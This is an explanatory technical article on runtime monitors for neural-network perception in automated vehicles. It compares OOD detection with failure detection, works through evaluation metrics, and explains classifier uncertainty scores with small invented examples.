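# Runtime self-monitoring of perception in automated driving: separate monitors for each task or one for all

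## What is runtime self-monitoring of driving perception?

Runtime self-monitoring means checking an automated vehicle's perception software for errors while the vehicle drives. Perception software turns the raw output of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road and the people and vehicles on it, which the control software then uses. Most current systems use deep neural networks trained on labelled examples. These networks make mistakes, and a wrong output often looks just like a correct one. Because no correct answer is available for comparison on the road, a monitor has to infer errors from other evidence.

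### One street scene, three tasks

A camera frame from a residential street might show a van at the kerb, a pedestrian stepping out from behind it, a cyclist further ahead and a dog crossing the road. The survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, covers three basic perception tasks: classification, object detection and semantic segmentation. Each would produce a different output from this frame.

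A classifier receives an image or a crop, such as the patch around the cyclist, and returns one label from a fixed list, along with a score for every label on the list. It can return the wrong label, such as "pedestrian" for the cyclist, but it cannot overlook the cyclist, because an earlier step has already cut out the patch.

An object detector receives the whole frame and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. It can fail in more ways. It may leave out the pedestrian, put a box around a shadow, place the cyclist's box too far to the left, or give a well-placed box the wrong class. Omissions are the difficult case for a monitor. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, call them silent failures because the planning software gets no signal that an object is missing from the list, and there may not even be a low-scoring box to doubt.

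The definition of a missed object varies between papers. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) counts an object as missed if it can't be matched to a predicted box of the same class with an overlap of at least 0.5. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *TRIM*, which deals with lidar, counts an object as missed if there is no detection of the right class within 3 metres of its centre. It considers only objects in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. A cyclist 60 metres away could therefore count as missed under the *LFA* rule but would fall outside the *TRIM* corridor.

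A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, such as road, pavement, person or vehicle. Its errors are regions with the wrong class. For example, it may label a pedestrian's legs as road or put the edge of the pavement in the wrong place. It also does not separate objects, so two overlapping pedestrians form one patch of "person".

The dog is a different kind of problem. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe this case in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* for a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street images with no dog class. Any class the network assigns to the dog's pixels will be wrong. A classifier with the same classes would also have to pick a wrong label, while a detector might return no box.

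A monitor's output has to fit these errors. One score per crop is enough for a classifier. For a detector, a score per box gives no information about objects the detector missed, which is one reason to score the whole frame instead. Segmentation monitors commonly produce an error map, an image-sized grid that marks the pixels likely to be wrong. Yatbaz and colleagues conclude in their survey that designers should choose monitors task by task, though differences in output alone do not prove that a method cannot work for more than one task.

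### Where a monitor reads, and what its alarm does

A monitor is a mechanism that runs alongside a perception model and outputs a score or an alarm when the model's output may be wrong. Many researchers call this introspection, and *TRIM* uses that word interchangeably with self-assessment, integrity monitoring and run-time monitoring. Others use the word differently. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025), in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, use "introspection" for the study of a network's inner states, mainly to understand or debug it. Ferreira and colleagues use it for methods that learn from past failures to predict new ones, which they classify as input monitoring.

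A monitor can draw its data from three places, and the first is the input. A simple input monitor looks for water drops on the lens or abnormal lighting. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) built a more ambitious one in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. A large pre-trained vision network converts each camera image into a list of features, and a statistical model estimates how typical those features are of the perception system's training images. Such a monitor is easy to add because it needs no access to the perception model. But it cannot detect weaknesses specific to that model, which can arise because networks trained on the same data may learn different features.

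Some monitors read a network's activations, the numbers it computes in its inner layers. Keser and Knoll's monitor takes activations from four stages of a detector's backbone (the part that turns the raw image into features), averages those from each stage into a short vector, and feeds the vectors to a small network that predicts whether the detector has missed anything in the frame. Choosing the layers is difficult. Ferreira and colleagues found that the best layers and methods differ between datasets, with no agreed guidance on which to use.

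Monitoring a network through its output takes the least extra computation, because a classifier already produces raw class scores, or logits. The softmax function rescales these into numbers that add up to one, and the monitor can treat a low top score as a warning. But rescaling the scores doesn't make them reliable, and networks often give wrong answers scores close to one.

A monitor can also combine these sources, but Yatbaz and colleagues found in their survey that most methods use only one part of the pipeline. Schotschneider and colleagues conclude that no single monitor covers every safety risk and recommend combining several.

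The response to an alarm depends on the vehicle's level of automation. At Level 3 of the standard scale of driving automation, a person must be ready to take over, so the alarm can start a handover. At Level 4 the vehicle cannot rely on that person, so the alarm can trigger a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. However, a handover may take too long when the danger is close, and emergency braking on a motorway can itself be dangerous. A milder response is to give one sensor less weight. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, describe a segmentation method that combines a colour image with depth data and uses uncertainty estimates to adjust how it combines them when the sensor data degrade.

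These responses need different information. A frame-level alarm is enough for a handover, but to reduce the camera's weight, the system must identify the camera as the source of the problem. Research has concentrated on the alarm and has rarely studied the response. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), for instance, describes one monitor that compares different perception models, another that detects unfamiliar scenes, and an automatic switch to a simpler fallback path. Its first evaluation tested the monitors separately and did not validate the switch.

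### Four families of monitor

The survey by Yatbaz and colleagues also sorts monitors by the kind of evidence they use.

Confidence monitors use the model's confidence scores. If the classifier gives the cyclist's patch 0.48 for "cyclist" and 0.45 for "pedestrian", the monitor raises an alarm. Some methods correct the scores to match actual error rates. Others run the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and measure how much the outputs vary, which multiplies the computation required. All these methods depend on how well the scores reflect real uncertainty.

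Performance monitors estimate how well the model is doing on the current frame by a standard measure of quality. For example, an extra network might use the detector's features to predict whether its mean average precision, the usual summary score for detectors, has fallen below an acceptable level. Keser and Knoll avoid mean average precision because it averages over classes and can hide a single missed object, such as a pedestrian behind a van.

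Inconsistency monitors check whether outputs from different perception sources conflict. For example, if a tracker has followed a cyclist through the last ten frames and the detector returns no cyclist in the eleventh, one of the two is probably wrong. These monitors can use sensors and software that the vehicle already carries, but they need enough of the sources to be right. If fog hides the cyclist from every module, the outputs agree and the monitor detects no error.

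Past-experience monitors use a record of how well the detector performed on earlier visits to the same place. If the pedestrian detector has often failed at a junction, the system can disable self-driving there. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that was granted or denied autonomy on this basis. The record is quick to look up, but it is of little use on a new road and can go out of date when the weather changes or construction starts.

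The borders between families are partly a matter of convention. Rahman and colleagues used three families and put many performance predictors under past experience, because these predictors learn from past successes and failures. The survey by Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman also puts stored activation patterns under past experience, whereas *TRIM* gives activation methods their own heading.

### How to score a monitor

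Most monitors output a number and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Experiments mostly use two measures, which the invented example below illustrates. In it, a monitor has given each of ten frames a suspicion score, and human labels later show whether the detector missed anything.

| Frame | Detector's result | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pedestrian missed | 0.95 |
| 2 | Nothing missed | 0.90 |
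| 3 | Cyclist missed | 0.80 |
| 4 | Car missed | 0.70 |
| 5 | Nothing missed | 0.60 |
| 6 | Pedestrian missed | 0.50 |
| 7 | Nothing missed | 0.40 |
| 8 | Nothing missed | 0.30 |
| 9 | Nothing missed | 0.20 |
| 10 | Nothing missed | 0.10 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a random good one. Four bad frames and six good ones make 24 pairs. Among the bad frames, frame 1 outscores all six good frames, frames 3 and 4 outscore five each, and frame 6 outscores four. The bad frame therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

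The false alarm rate at 95% recall is the share of good frames that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch at least 95% of the bad ones. With only four bad frames, the monitor must catch all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.50. The monitor then also flags two of the six good frames, 2 and 5, for a false alarm rate of 0.33.

Real results can be much worse than the example. The best monitor in *TRIM* reached an AUROC of 0.704. Set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it would also flag 75.9% of the frames in which the detector missed nothing (the false alarm rate).

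If we instead treat the good frames as the "positive" class, the threshold must let at least 95% of them pass, which here means all six, including frame 2 with its score of 0.90. Only frame 1 still raises an alarm. The other three of the four bad frames (3, 4 and 6) also pass, so the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate" is 0.75. The monitor, the frames and the AUROC are unchanged.

Both figures go by the name FPR95. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, warn that they are in fact different metrics. The confusion is worst between two bodies of research. Papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data, often count the familiar inputs as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the source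 of a widely used method called ODIN, did so, and Keser and colleagues do so for driving scenes. Papers on failures, such as *TRIM*, tend to count the failures. (The two fields also look for different things, since an unfamiliar input need not cause an error.)

However, the field's name does not reliably indicate which cases a paper counts as positive. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) counts correct predictions as positive. Among OOD papers, *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found studies that cite one another yet switch conventions without explanation. Papers still differed in 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* counted familiar inputs as positive and *OOD-RL-Bench* counted anomalies. Comparing two FPR95 figures therefore first requires checking which cases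 each threshold was set to catch.

A good score on one test set may also not carry over to another, and a vehicle's threshold has to be set before the vehicle encounters an unfamiliar scene. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set ODIN's threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then tested it on several collections of unfamiliar images. It missed 4.3% of the images in one collection and 50.9% in another.

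### Four designs

An automated vehicle can have a separate monitor for each perception task or one monitor for all of them. Which is better depends on what "one monitor" means, because researchers use words such as "unified" for quite different arrangements.

With separate monitors, each task has its own mechanism for detecting errors. The classifier might have a confidence check, the detector a comparison with a tracker, and the segmentation network an error map. Engineers can design each monitor for the errors of its task, but they have to build and maintain all of them.

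Another proposal is to use the same method for every task but train a separate copy for each. Rahman and colleagues describe ConfidNet, a network that learns to estimate a model's confidence, which its developers applied to both classification and segmentation. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2021) come closer to a common monitor in *See Yourself in Others*. Their network takes in the image and the outputs of several tasks, including segmentation and depth estimation, and combines the uncertainties of all of them. They call the structure unified, but they train it on the errors of one chosen task at a time, so segmentation and depth still need separate monitors.

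Monitoring can also use features shared across tasks, with a separate monitoring head for each task. Many driving networks already share their early layers. *AurigaNet* (2026), for example, has a single encoder that feeds three heads, for drivable areas, traffic objects and lanes. In *Robust Monocular Localization in Sparse HD Maps Leveraging Multi-Task Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), one backbone feeds a segmentation head and a detection head, and each head estimates the uncertainty of its own output, so each task has its own warning.

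A monitor is fully shared only if it gives a single score for all tasks. The input monitor of Keser and colleagues gives each camera image one score, regardless of how the perception software uses the image. A bad score makes every task suspect at once, but the score may well stay good when the detector misses a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene.

Evidence for one of these designs does not necessarily support another. If ConfidNet works for both classification and segmentation, the method transfers between tasks, but one trained monitor may still be unable to serve both. Consistency checks, which test whether two modules, sensors or successive frames agree as they should, can be used in any of the four designs. When the segmentation network marks a patch as "person" and the detector has no box there, the disagreement is evidence about both tasks but does not by itself show which output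 is wrong.

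## Is an unfamiliar input the same thing as a perception failure?

An unfamiliar input and a perception failure are different, although they often occur together. A pedestrian detector may find every pedestrian on a snowy street even though its training images contained no snow. It may also miss a pedestrian behind a van on a sunny street much like thousands in its training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector should raise an alarm on the snowy street, and a failure detector should raise one on the sunny street.

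Much research on monitors tries to detect unfamiliar inputs in the hope of catching wrong outputs. Schotschneider and colleagues' survey lists 16 monitors and what each one detects. Ten detect unfamiliar inputs, and only three detect wrong outputs themselves, including one that detects both.

Semantic shift is unfamiliar content, such as a dog, which has no class in Cityscapes. Covariate shift is unfamiliar appearance, such as a street in fog or at night. The object classes are still the same, so the network may label a car correctly.

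### What a perfect OOD detector would catch

Suppose a vehicle records 1,000 frames, of which 100 are unfamiliar. Its perception model fails on 40 of those and on 60 of the 900 familiar ones. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar frames | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Familiar frames | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A perfect OOD detector flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar frames. It catches 40 of the 100 failures, and the other 60 alarms are false. Its AUROC is 1 for detecting unfamiliar frames but 0.67 for detecting failures, counting ties as half.

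Unfamiliarity is still useful evidence of failure here, because the model fails on 40% of the unfamiliar frames and on fewer than 7% of the familiar ones. How much it helps depends on how common unfamiliar frames are. If 10 of the 1,000 frames were unfamiliar and the failure rates stayed the same, a perfect OOD detector would catch 4 of 70 failures.

### The case for scoring monitors on failures

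In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that OOD detection is only a stand-in for what engineers want. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and they call the detection of all other inputs out-of-model-scope detection, which is the same as failure detection. The scope is specific to each trained model, so retraining the network on the same data can change it.

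They also point out that "unfamiliar" has no sharp boundary. When they brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No step is the obvious point where the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). By contrast, it is easy to check whether a prediction is wrong by comparing it with a label.

The study paired each of three image datasets with nine sets of unfamiliar images to measure the gap between detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting perception failures. Three sets contained new classes, three contained blurred, brightened or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to fool a network. With two networks per dataset, this gave 54 test cases.

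The researchers first simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known origin of every image. In tests with new classes, it caught less than 93% of the failures in the median case, and it did worse on altered and attacked images. Each test mixed familiar images with a whole set of unfamiliar ones, so the share of unfamiliar images was probably far larger than on an ordinary drive. By the arithmetic above, the detector could catch a much smaller proportion of failures on the road.

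They then compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting failures or OOD images. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags activations outside the ranges recorded in training, had the highest recall for failures but not for OOD images. An engineer who chose by OOD results could therefore pick the wrong monitor for detecting failures. Fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box only to training images that the network classified correctly raised its average recall of failures from 0.75 to 0.77, while average precision (the share of alarms that were right) stayed at 0.68. The gain is small, but the change takes little extra effort.

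*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reached a similar view through a broader comparison. OOD researchers had tested their scores almost entirely on new classes, and misclassification researchers had tested theirs almost entirely on familiar images, though both groups said they wanted to catch a classifier's errors. The study tested both groups' scores in the same way on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides.

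Its measure is AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the error rate among the predictions a monitor accepts, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Unlike AUROC, it also reflects the classifier's accuracy, which matters because some monitoring methods change how the classifier is trained.

No published score beat a simple softmax baseline across the whole range of tests. The table compares the top softmax score with Mahalanobis distance, a common OOD score that measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest training class. The figures show AURC for vision transformers (a type of neural network) trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

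| Test images | Top softmax score | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known categories, new subtypes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The OOD score did better on two of the three sets with new classes and worse on everything else. Scores trained to predict failures also performed poorly. For example, ConfidNet's AURC on familiar wildlife photographs was 14.3%, against 6.2% for the softmax score (lower is better).

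The study also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax scores to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked against each other. For one vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for detecting failures from 0.859 to 0.949. Some methods reported to beat the softmax baseline may have done so partly because of this rounding.

Later criticism has focused more on the measure than on the main finding. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) showed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that AURC gives too much weight to high-confidence failures. Their replacement, AUGRC, measures the average risk of an undetected failure. It substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets, so the exact order of methods is uncertain.

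Simple scores have nevertheless performed well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, used both measures and found that simple probability scores detected misclassifications best. For convolutional networks, an older type than transformers, scores based on distances between features became more competitive as images grew less familiar. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that elaborate alternatives rarely beat simple baselines at detecting failures. All this evidence comes from classification, however, so it does not cover objects that a detector misses.

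### Do OOD methods measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept OOD detection as a goal but argue that most methods cannot achieve it, because these methods depend on a classifier trained only to tell familiar classes apart. That training does not require the classifier to learn what separates those classes from everything else.

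In one experiment, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs. Dogs share much the same features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance.

Scores based on logits have a different weakness, since they measure uncertainty about which label to choose. A photograph of several known objects can produce high uncertainty even though it is familiar, and a strange texture can produce none. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, a threshold on the top softmax score that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

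To find out whether a better score could solve the problem, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage no real monitor would have. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect 1 on a difficult set of new classes. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because their classifier was linear and used only the last layer's features. A non-linear classifier, or one that reads earlier layers, might do better.

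Larger networks do help. On the same difficult set, the softmax score missed 83.2% of unfamiliar images with a small network and 56.2% with the very large one. Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted a trained class as unfamiliar, and correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. It does not find the same fault in the tests of Li, Lu and colleagues, and it describes their argument as complementary to its own.

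How much the argument matters for a vehicle depends on the monitor's purpose. If a familiar but ambiguous photograph triggers an alarm, that is an error for an OOD detector, but it may be correct for a failure detector, because classifiers often misclassify ambiguous images. The dog that looks like a cat is a worse case, because the network mislabels it without producing a warning signal for either kind of monitor.

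The criticism of classifiers does not directly apply to the input monitor of Keser and colleagues, because its features come from a general pre-trained network. Li, Lu and colleagues have a separate objection to monitors that estimate how typical an input is. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), where p(x) is the density of familiar data, but a density model estimates only p(x).

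Their one-dimensional example has familiar values spread around 0 and unfamiliar values spread equally widely around 2. An accurate model of the familiar data gives −2 and 2 the same density, so both get the same score, although −2 is much more likely to be familiar. Density is therefore not the best possible score, but an imperfect score can still be useful when nobody knows what the unfamiliar data will look like.

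### Why unfamiliarity still matters

Supporters of OOD detection can reasonably reply that engineers cannot collect failures on unfamiliar inputs in advance, so a monitor trained on known failures may miss new kinds. The poor results of ConfidNet and similar learned scores outside their original tests support this view.

Failure records also depend on the dataset's labels. If a dataset has no label for dogs, a detector that misses a dog makes no recorded error, and a monitor trained on those records learns to classify the frame as fine. An OOD detector might still flag the dog.

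However, OOD methods still depend partly on knowing which threats to expect. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied how to set the alarm thresholds of 24 monitors against nine threats, including new classes, image changes and attacks. None of the monitors needed examples of failures to produce its score, but thresholds worked best when the researchers tuned them on familiar images plus examples of the threat used in the test. Without examples of that threat, tuning on familiar images alone generally worked better than adding a mixture of other threats.

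The most direct comparison of the two targets comes from aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests both kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. The OOD monitor checks four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and raises an alarm if any is extreme compared with the training images. The failure monitor compares values from the network's last layer with those from correct detections in training. Each figure in the table is a share of all images in that row.

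| Test images | Network wrong | OOD monitor: caught | OOD monitor: false alarms | Failure monitor: caught | Failure monitor: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |

On normal images, the two monitors caught about the same share of failures, but the failure monitor raised fewer than half as many false alarms. Together they caught 7.1% of failures, so they mostly caught different ones. In heavy noise, the failure monitor missed nearly all failures, perhaps because the noise disturbed the network values it depends on. The OOD monitor caught them all, but only because it rejected every image. It also did poorly on medium frosted blur, so it does not reliably detect every change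 in appearance. These are two simple monitors on one task, and better monitors might compare differently.

### Which target suits which use

Failure detection is the right goal when the vehicle must decide whether to trust a particular output, such as whether to brake for a detected object or give the camera less weight. It is also the better measure for comparing monitors, including those built as OOD detectors. The tests should still include unfamiliar inputs, and Ferreira and colleagues recommend that they cover every threat identified in a safety analysis.

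OOD detection suits a different decision, which is whether the vehicle should rely on its perception at all in the current conditions. In a kind of scene that nobody has tested, the error rates of both the perception model and its failure monitor are unknown, so an alarm can be justified even if the current output is correct. Dario and colleagues accept many false alarms on corrupted images because they consider such images rare. That reasoning is weaker where fog is common, and it may be better there to train the perception model to cope with fog than to stop for it.

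A vehicle can run two monitors in sequence, with an OOD monitor rejecting clearly unfamiliar inputs and a failure monitor judging the rest. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement for classifiers, with one score and threshold for unfamiliar inputs and another for failures. The second score helped noticeably when unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. One of the paper's measures uses the pair of thresholds that worked best on the test data, so a vehicle with thresholds fixed in advance may gain less.

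Whether one monitor can serve several tasks also depends on what it is meant to detect. One OOD score can cover all the tasks trained on the same images, but failures are specific to each task.

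## How can a monitor tell that a classifier is wrong?

Classification is the simplest task to monitor because a classifier gives one answer per image or crop, so the monitor does not have to check for missed objects. Many monitors for detectors and segmentation networks reuse scores first developed for classifiers.

A classifier processes an image x in three steps. Its inner layers turn x into a list of features, f. Its last layer turns the features into one logit zᵢ for each class i, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

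pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A monitor can compute a score at any of these steps. The table lists seven common scores, where C is the number of classes. The sections below explain the other symbols.

| Score | Formula | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max pᵢ | Low |
| Maximum logit | max zᵢ | Low |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zᵢ) | High |
| ODIN | max pᵢ, using the logits zᵢ(x′) / T | Low |
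| Mahalanobis distance | smallest (f − μᵢ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μᵢ) over all classes | High |
| k-nearest-neighbour distance | distance from f / ‖f‖ to the k-th nearest training example | High |
| GradNorm | (sum of the absolute features) × Σ abs(pᵢ − 1/C) | Low |

### What softmax discards

Suppose a classifier knows three classes, cyclist, pedestrian and car, and produces these logits for three crops:

| | Crop A | Crop B | Crop C |
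|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 5, 1, 0 | 10, 6, 5 | 10, 9.9, 0 |
| Top probability | 0.976 | 0.976 | 0.525 |
| Maximum logit | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Energy | −5.02 | −10.02 | −10.64 |

For crop A, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1, so the top probability is 148.4 / 152.1, or 0.976. Crop B's logits are crop A's with 5 added to each. This multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so all three probabilities stay the same. Softmax probabilities therefore depend only on the differences between the logits, not on their overall level.

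The maximum logit and the energy both reflect the overall level of the logits. The logarithm of the top probability equals the maximum logit plus the energy. From A to B, the maximum logit rises by 5 and the energy falls by 5, so the top probability does not change.

A low level may mean that the image contains little that resembles any known class, so crop A would be more suspect than crop B. But the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training does not directly reward a high level on familiar images. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the level helps.

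Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared 18 scoring methods on unfamiliar images. They paired each of four collections of familiar images with a "near" group of unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones and a "far" group that differs more. Energy had a higher AUROC than the top softmax probability on all four far groups, but on only one near group.

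Crop C shows a weakness of using energy to detect wrong answers. The classifier can barely separate cyclist from pedestrian, so an error is likely, and the top probability falls to 0.525. Yet the crop's energy is the lowest of the three, so by that score it looks the least suspicious. This helps explain why plain softmax scores do well at detecting misclassifications, even though other scores often beat them at detecting unfamiliar images.

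### Changing the temperature and the input

One of ODIN's two changes to the softmax score is to divide the logits by a temperature T, often a large number, before applying softmax. At T = 10, crops A and B both get a top probability of 0.44. At very high temperatures, the score depends almost entirely on how far the top logit is above the average logit. It still doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, since adding 5 to every logit also adds 5 to the average.

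ODIN also changes the image slightly. It works out how each pixel affects the top probability and moves every pixel a small step ε in the direction that raises it:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of log max pᵢ with respect to x)

The classifier then runs again on x′. The step tends to raise the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar images, so it improves detection only if some familiar images gain enough to overtake unfamiliar images that had scored higher. Wang and Xiao prove more generally that if a method changes every image's score and no scores are tied, the change in AUROC is the share of familiar–unfamiliar pairs whose order it corrects minus the share whose order it makes wrong.

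In their own experiments, they moved features rather than pixels towards the known classes. A rule they chose on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, raised AUROC by 0.011 on held-out images from the same source. The same settings lowered AUROC by 0.004 to 0.014 on the other three collections. ODIN's step size could have the same problem, so a value tuned on one dataset needs checking on another.

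### Distances and gradients

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's feature vector lies from μᵢ, the average feature vector of class i in the training data. It divides by the variation recorded in a covariance matrix S, which describes how much the features vary around the class averages and how they vary together. A deviation therefore counts for more where the training images hardly differ. If one feature has a variance of 4 and another a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score for the first feature and 16 for the second.

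S is the same for every class, and sharing a scale can make a large difference. Wang and Xiao tested a related score that measures closeness to a few stored training examples per class. With a separate scale for each class, its AUROC on ImageNet-1K validation images was 0.732, compared with 0.848 for the top softmax probability. Using one scale for all classes raised it to 0.871, and replacing the stored examples with their class average raised it to 0.902.

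The k-nearest-neighbour score scales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance from the new image's vector to the k-th closest training vector. It does not assume that a class forms a single cluster, so a class can have several, such as cyclists seen from the side and cyclists seen from behind. However, the vehicle must store and search a large set of training features.

The Trust Score, described in the survey by Yatbaz and colleagues, uses distances to neighbouring training examples to check the predicted label directly. It divides the distance to the nearest other class by the distance to the predicted class, so a score below 1 means that another class is closer. If the classifier labels a crop "pedestrian" but the crop lies 4 units from the pedestrians and 2 from the cyclists, the score is 0.5. A monitor that used only the distance to the nearest class would measure 2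 and might not raise an alarm.

GradNorm measures the size of the last layer's gradient, which is how strongly its weights would have to change if the correct answer were "all classes equally likely". This gradient reduces to the product in the table, which multiplies the total size of the features by a measure of how far the probabilities are from equal. That measure is 1.28 for both crop A and crop B, so GradNorm separates them only if their features differ in total size.

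### Running several networks

These scores all assess a single trained network, but a monitor can instead compare several answers to the same image. An ensemble gets these answers from networks trained separately for the same task. Monte Carlo dropout runs one trained network repeatedly with random neurons switched off.

The monitor averages the probabilities from all the runs, and it can also measure how much they differ between runs. Suppose four runs on one crop each give cyclist and pedestrian a probability of 0.5. On another crop, two runs give cyclist a probability of 1, and the other two give pedestrian a probability of 1. The average for each class is 0.5 on both crops, but the runs differ only on the second.

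A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread. The monitor averages the probabilities from all the runs, takes the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual runs. The result is 0 for the first crop and log 2, or about 0.69, for the second. A failure monitor should flag both crops as suspect. Disagreement alone is not enough for this, because it can be low when several networks are equally unsure or make the same mistake.

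Some ensembles deliberately train their members differently. Yatbaz and colleagues describe one that splits the training data into K parts and trains K classifiers, each treating a different part as unfamiliar. The monitor combines their softmax outputs into one score.

The drawback is that ten runs need about ten times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout can reduce this by switching off neurons only in the later layers and reusing the early layers' results. An ensemble of ten networks also needs ten times the training and storage.

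Running an ensemble can take less computation when the input is video. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) describes a method for traffic signs that a vehicle tracks over several frames. The method sends each frame to only one member of the ensemble and combines the answers over the sequence. It kept the benefits of an ordinary ensemble for accuracy and uncertainty without the added computation, and it detected unfamiliar inputs better than single networks did. However, the vehicle still has to store every network, and it needs several views of the sign before it has the full ensemble's answer.

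### Stored activation patterns and boxes

Some monitors keep a record of the network's activations during training and check whether new activations fit it. Chih-Hong Cheng's group published an early version in 2019. The monitor marks each neuron in a chosen layer as 1 if active and 0 if not, and stores the resulting binary patterns for each class.

On the road, the monitor compares the new pattern with the stored patterns of the predicted class and counts the positions where it differs from the closest one. This count is called the Hamming distance. For example, the distance between 10110 and 10011 is two. The monitor raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold.

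Also in 2019, Thomas Henzinger's group used ranges instead of binary patterns. For each class, their monitor records the lowest and highest value of each neuron on the training images. Together these ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron. The monitor raises an alarm if a new image's neuron values fall outside the box of the predicted class. This is the Outside-the-Box monitor that Guérin and colleagues tested.

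Both designs can catch a wrong label on a familiar object, although Schotschneider and colleagues list them as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. If the network labels a cyclist "pedestrian", its activations may still fit those recorded for cyclists and not those recorded for pedestrians. The check fails if the error occurs early in the network and the later activations look just like a pedestrian's.

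A binary pattern does not distinguish an activation of 0.1 from one of 10. A box keeps each neuron's range but does not record how neurons vary together. If two neurons always had equal values in training, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the box still accepts (1, 3). Mahalanobis distance can penalise that combination because its covariance matrix records the relationship. Using several smaller boxes per class also reduces the problem.

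One unusual training image can stretch a box, and adding more images never shrinks it. More data therefore tends to reduce false alarms but can make the monitor miss more errors. Researchers later tried to make the records more informative. Yatbaz and colleagues describe an extension of binary patterns to several layers, and Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor that asks people to label unfamiliar cases and then updates both itself and the classifier. Other researchers have adapted boxes to object detectors.

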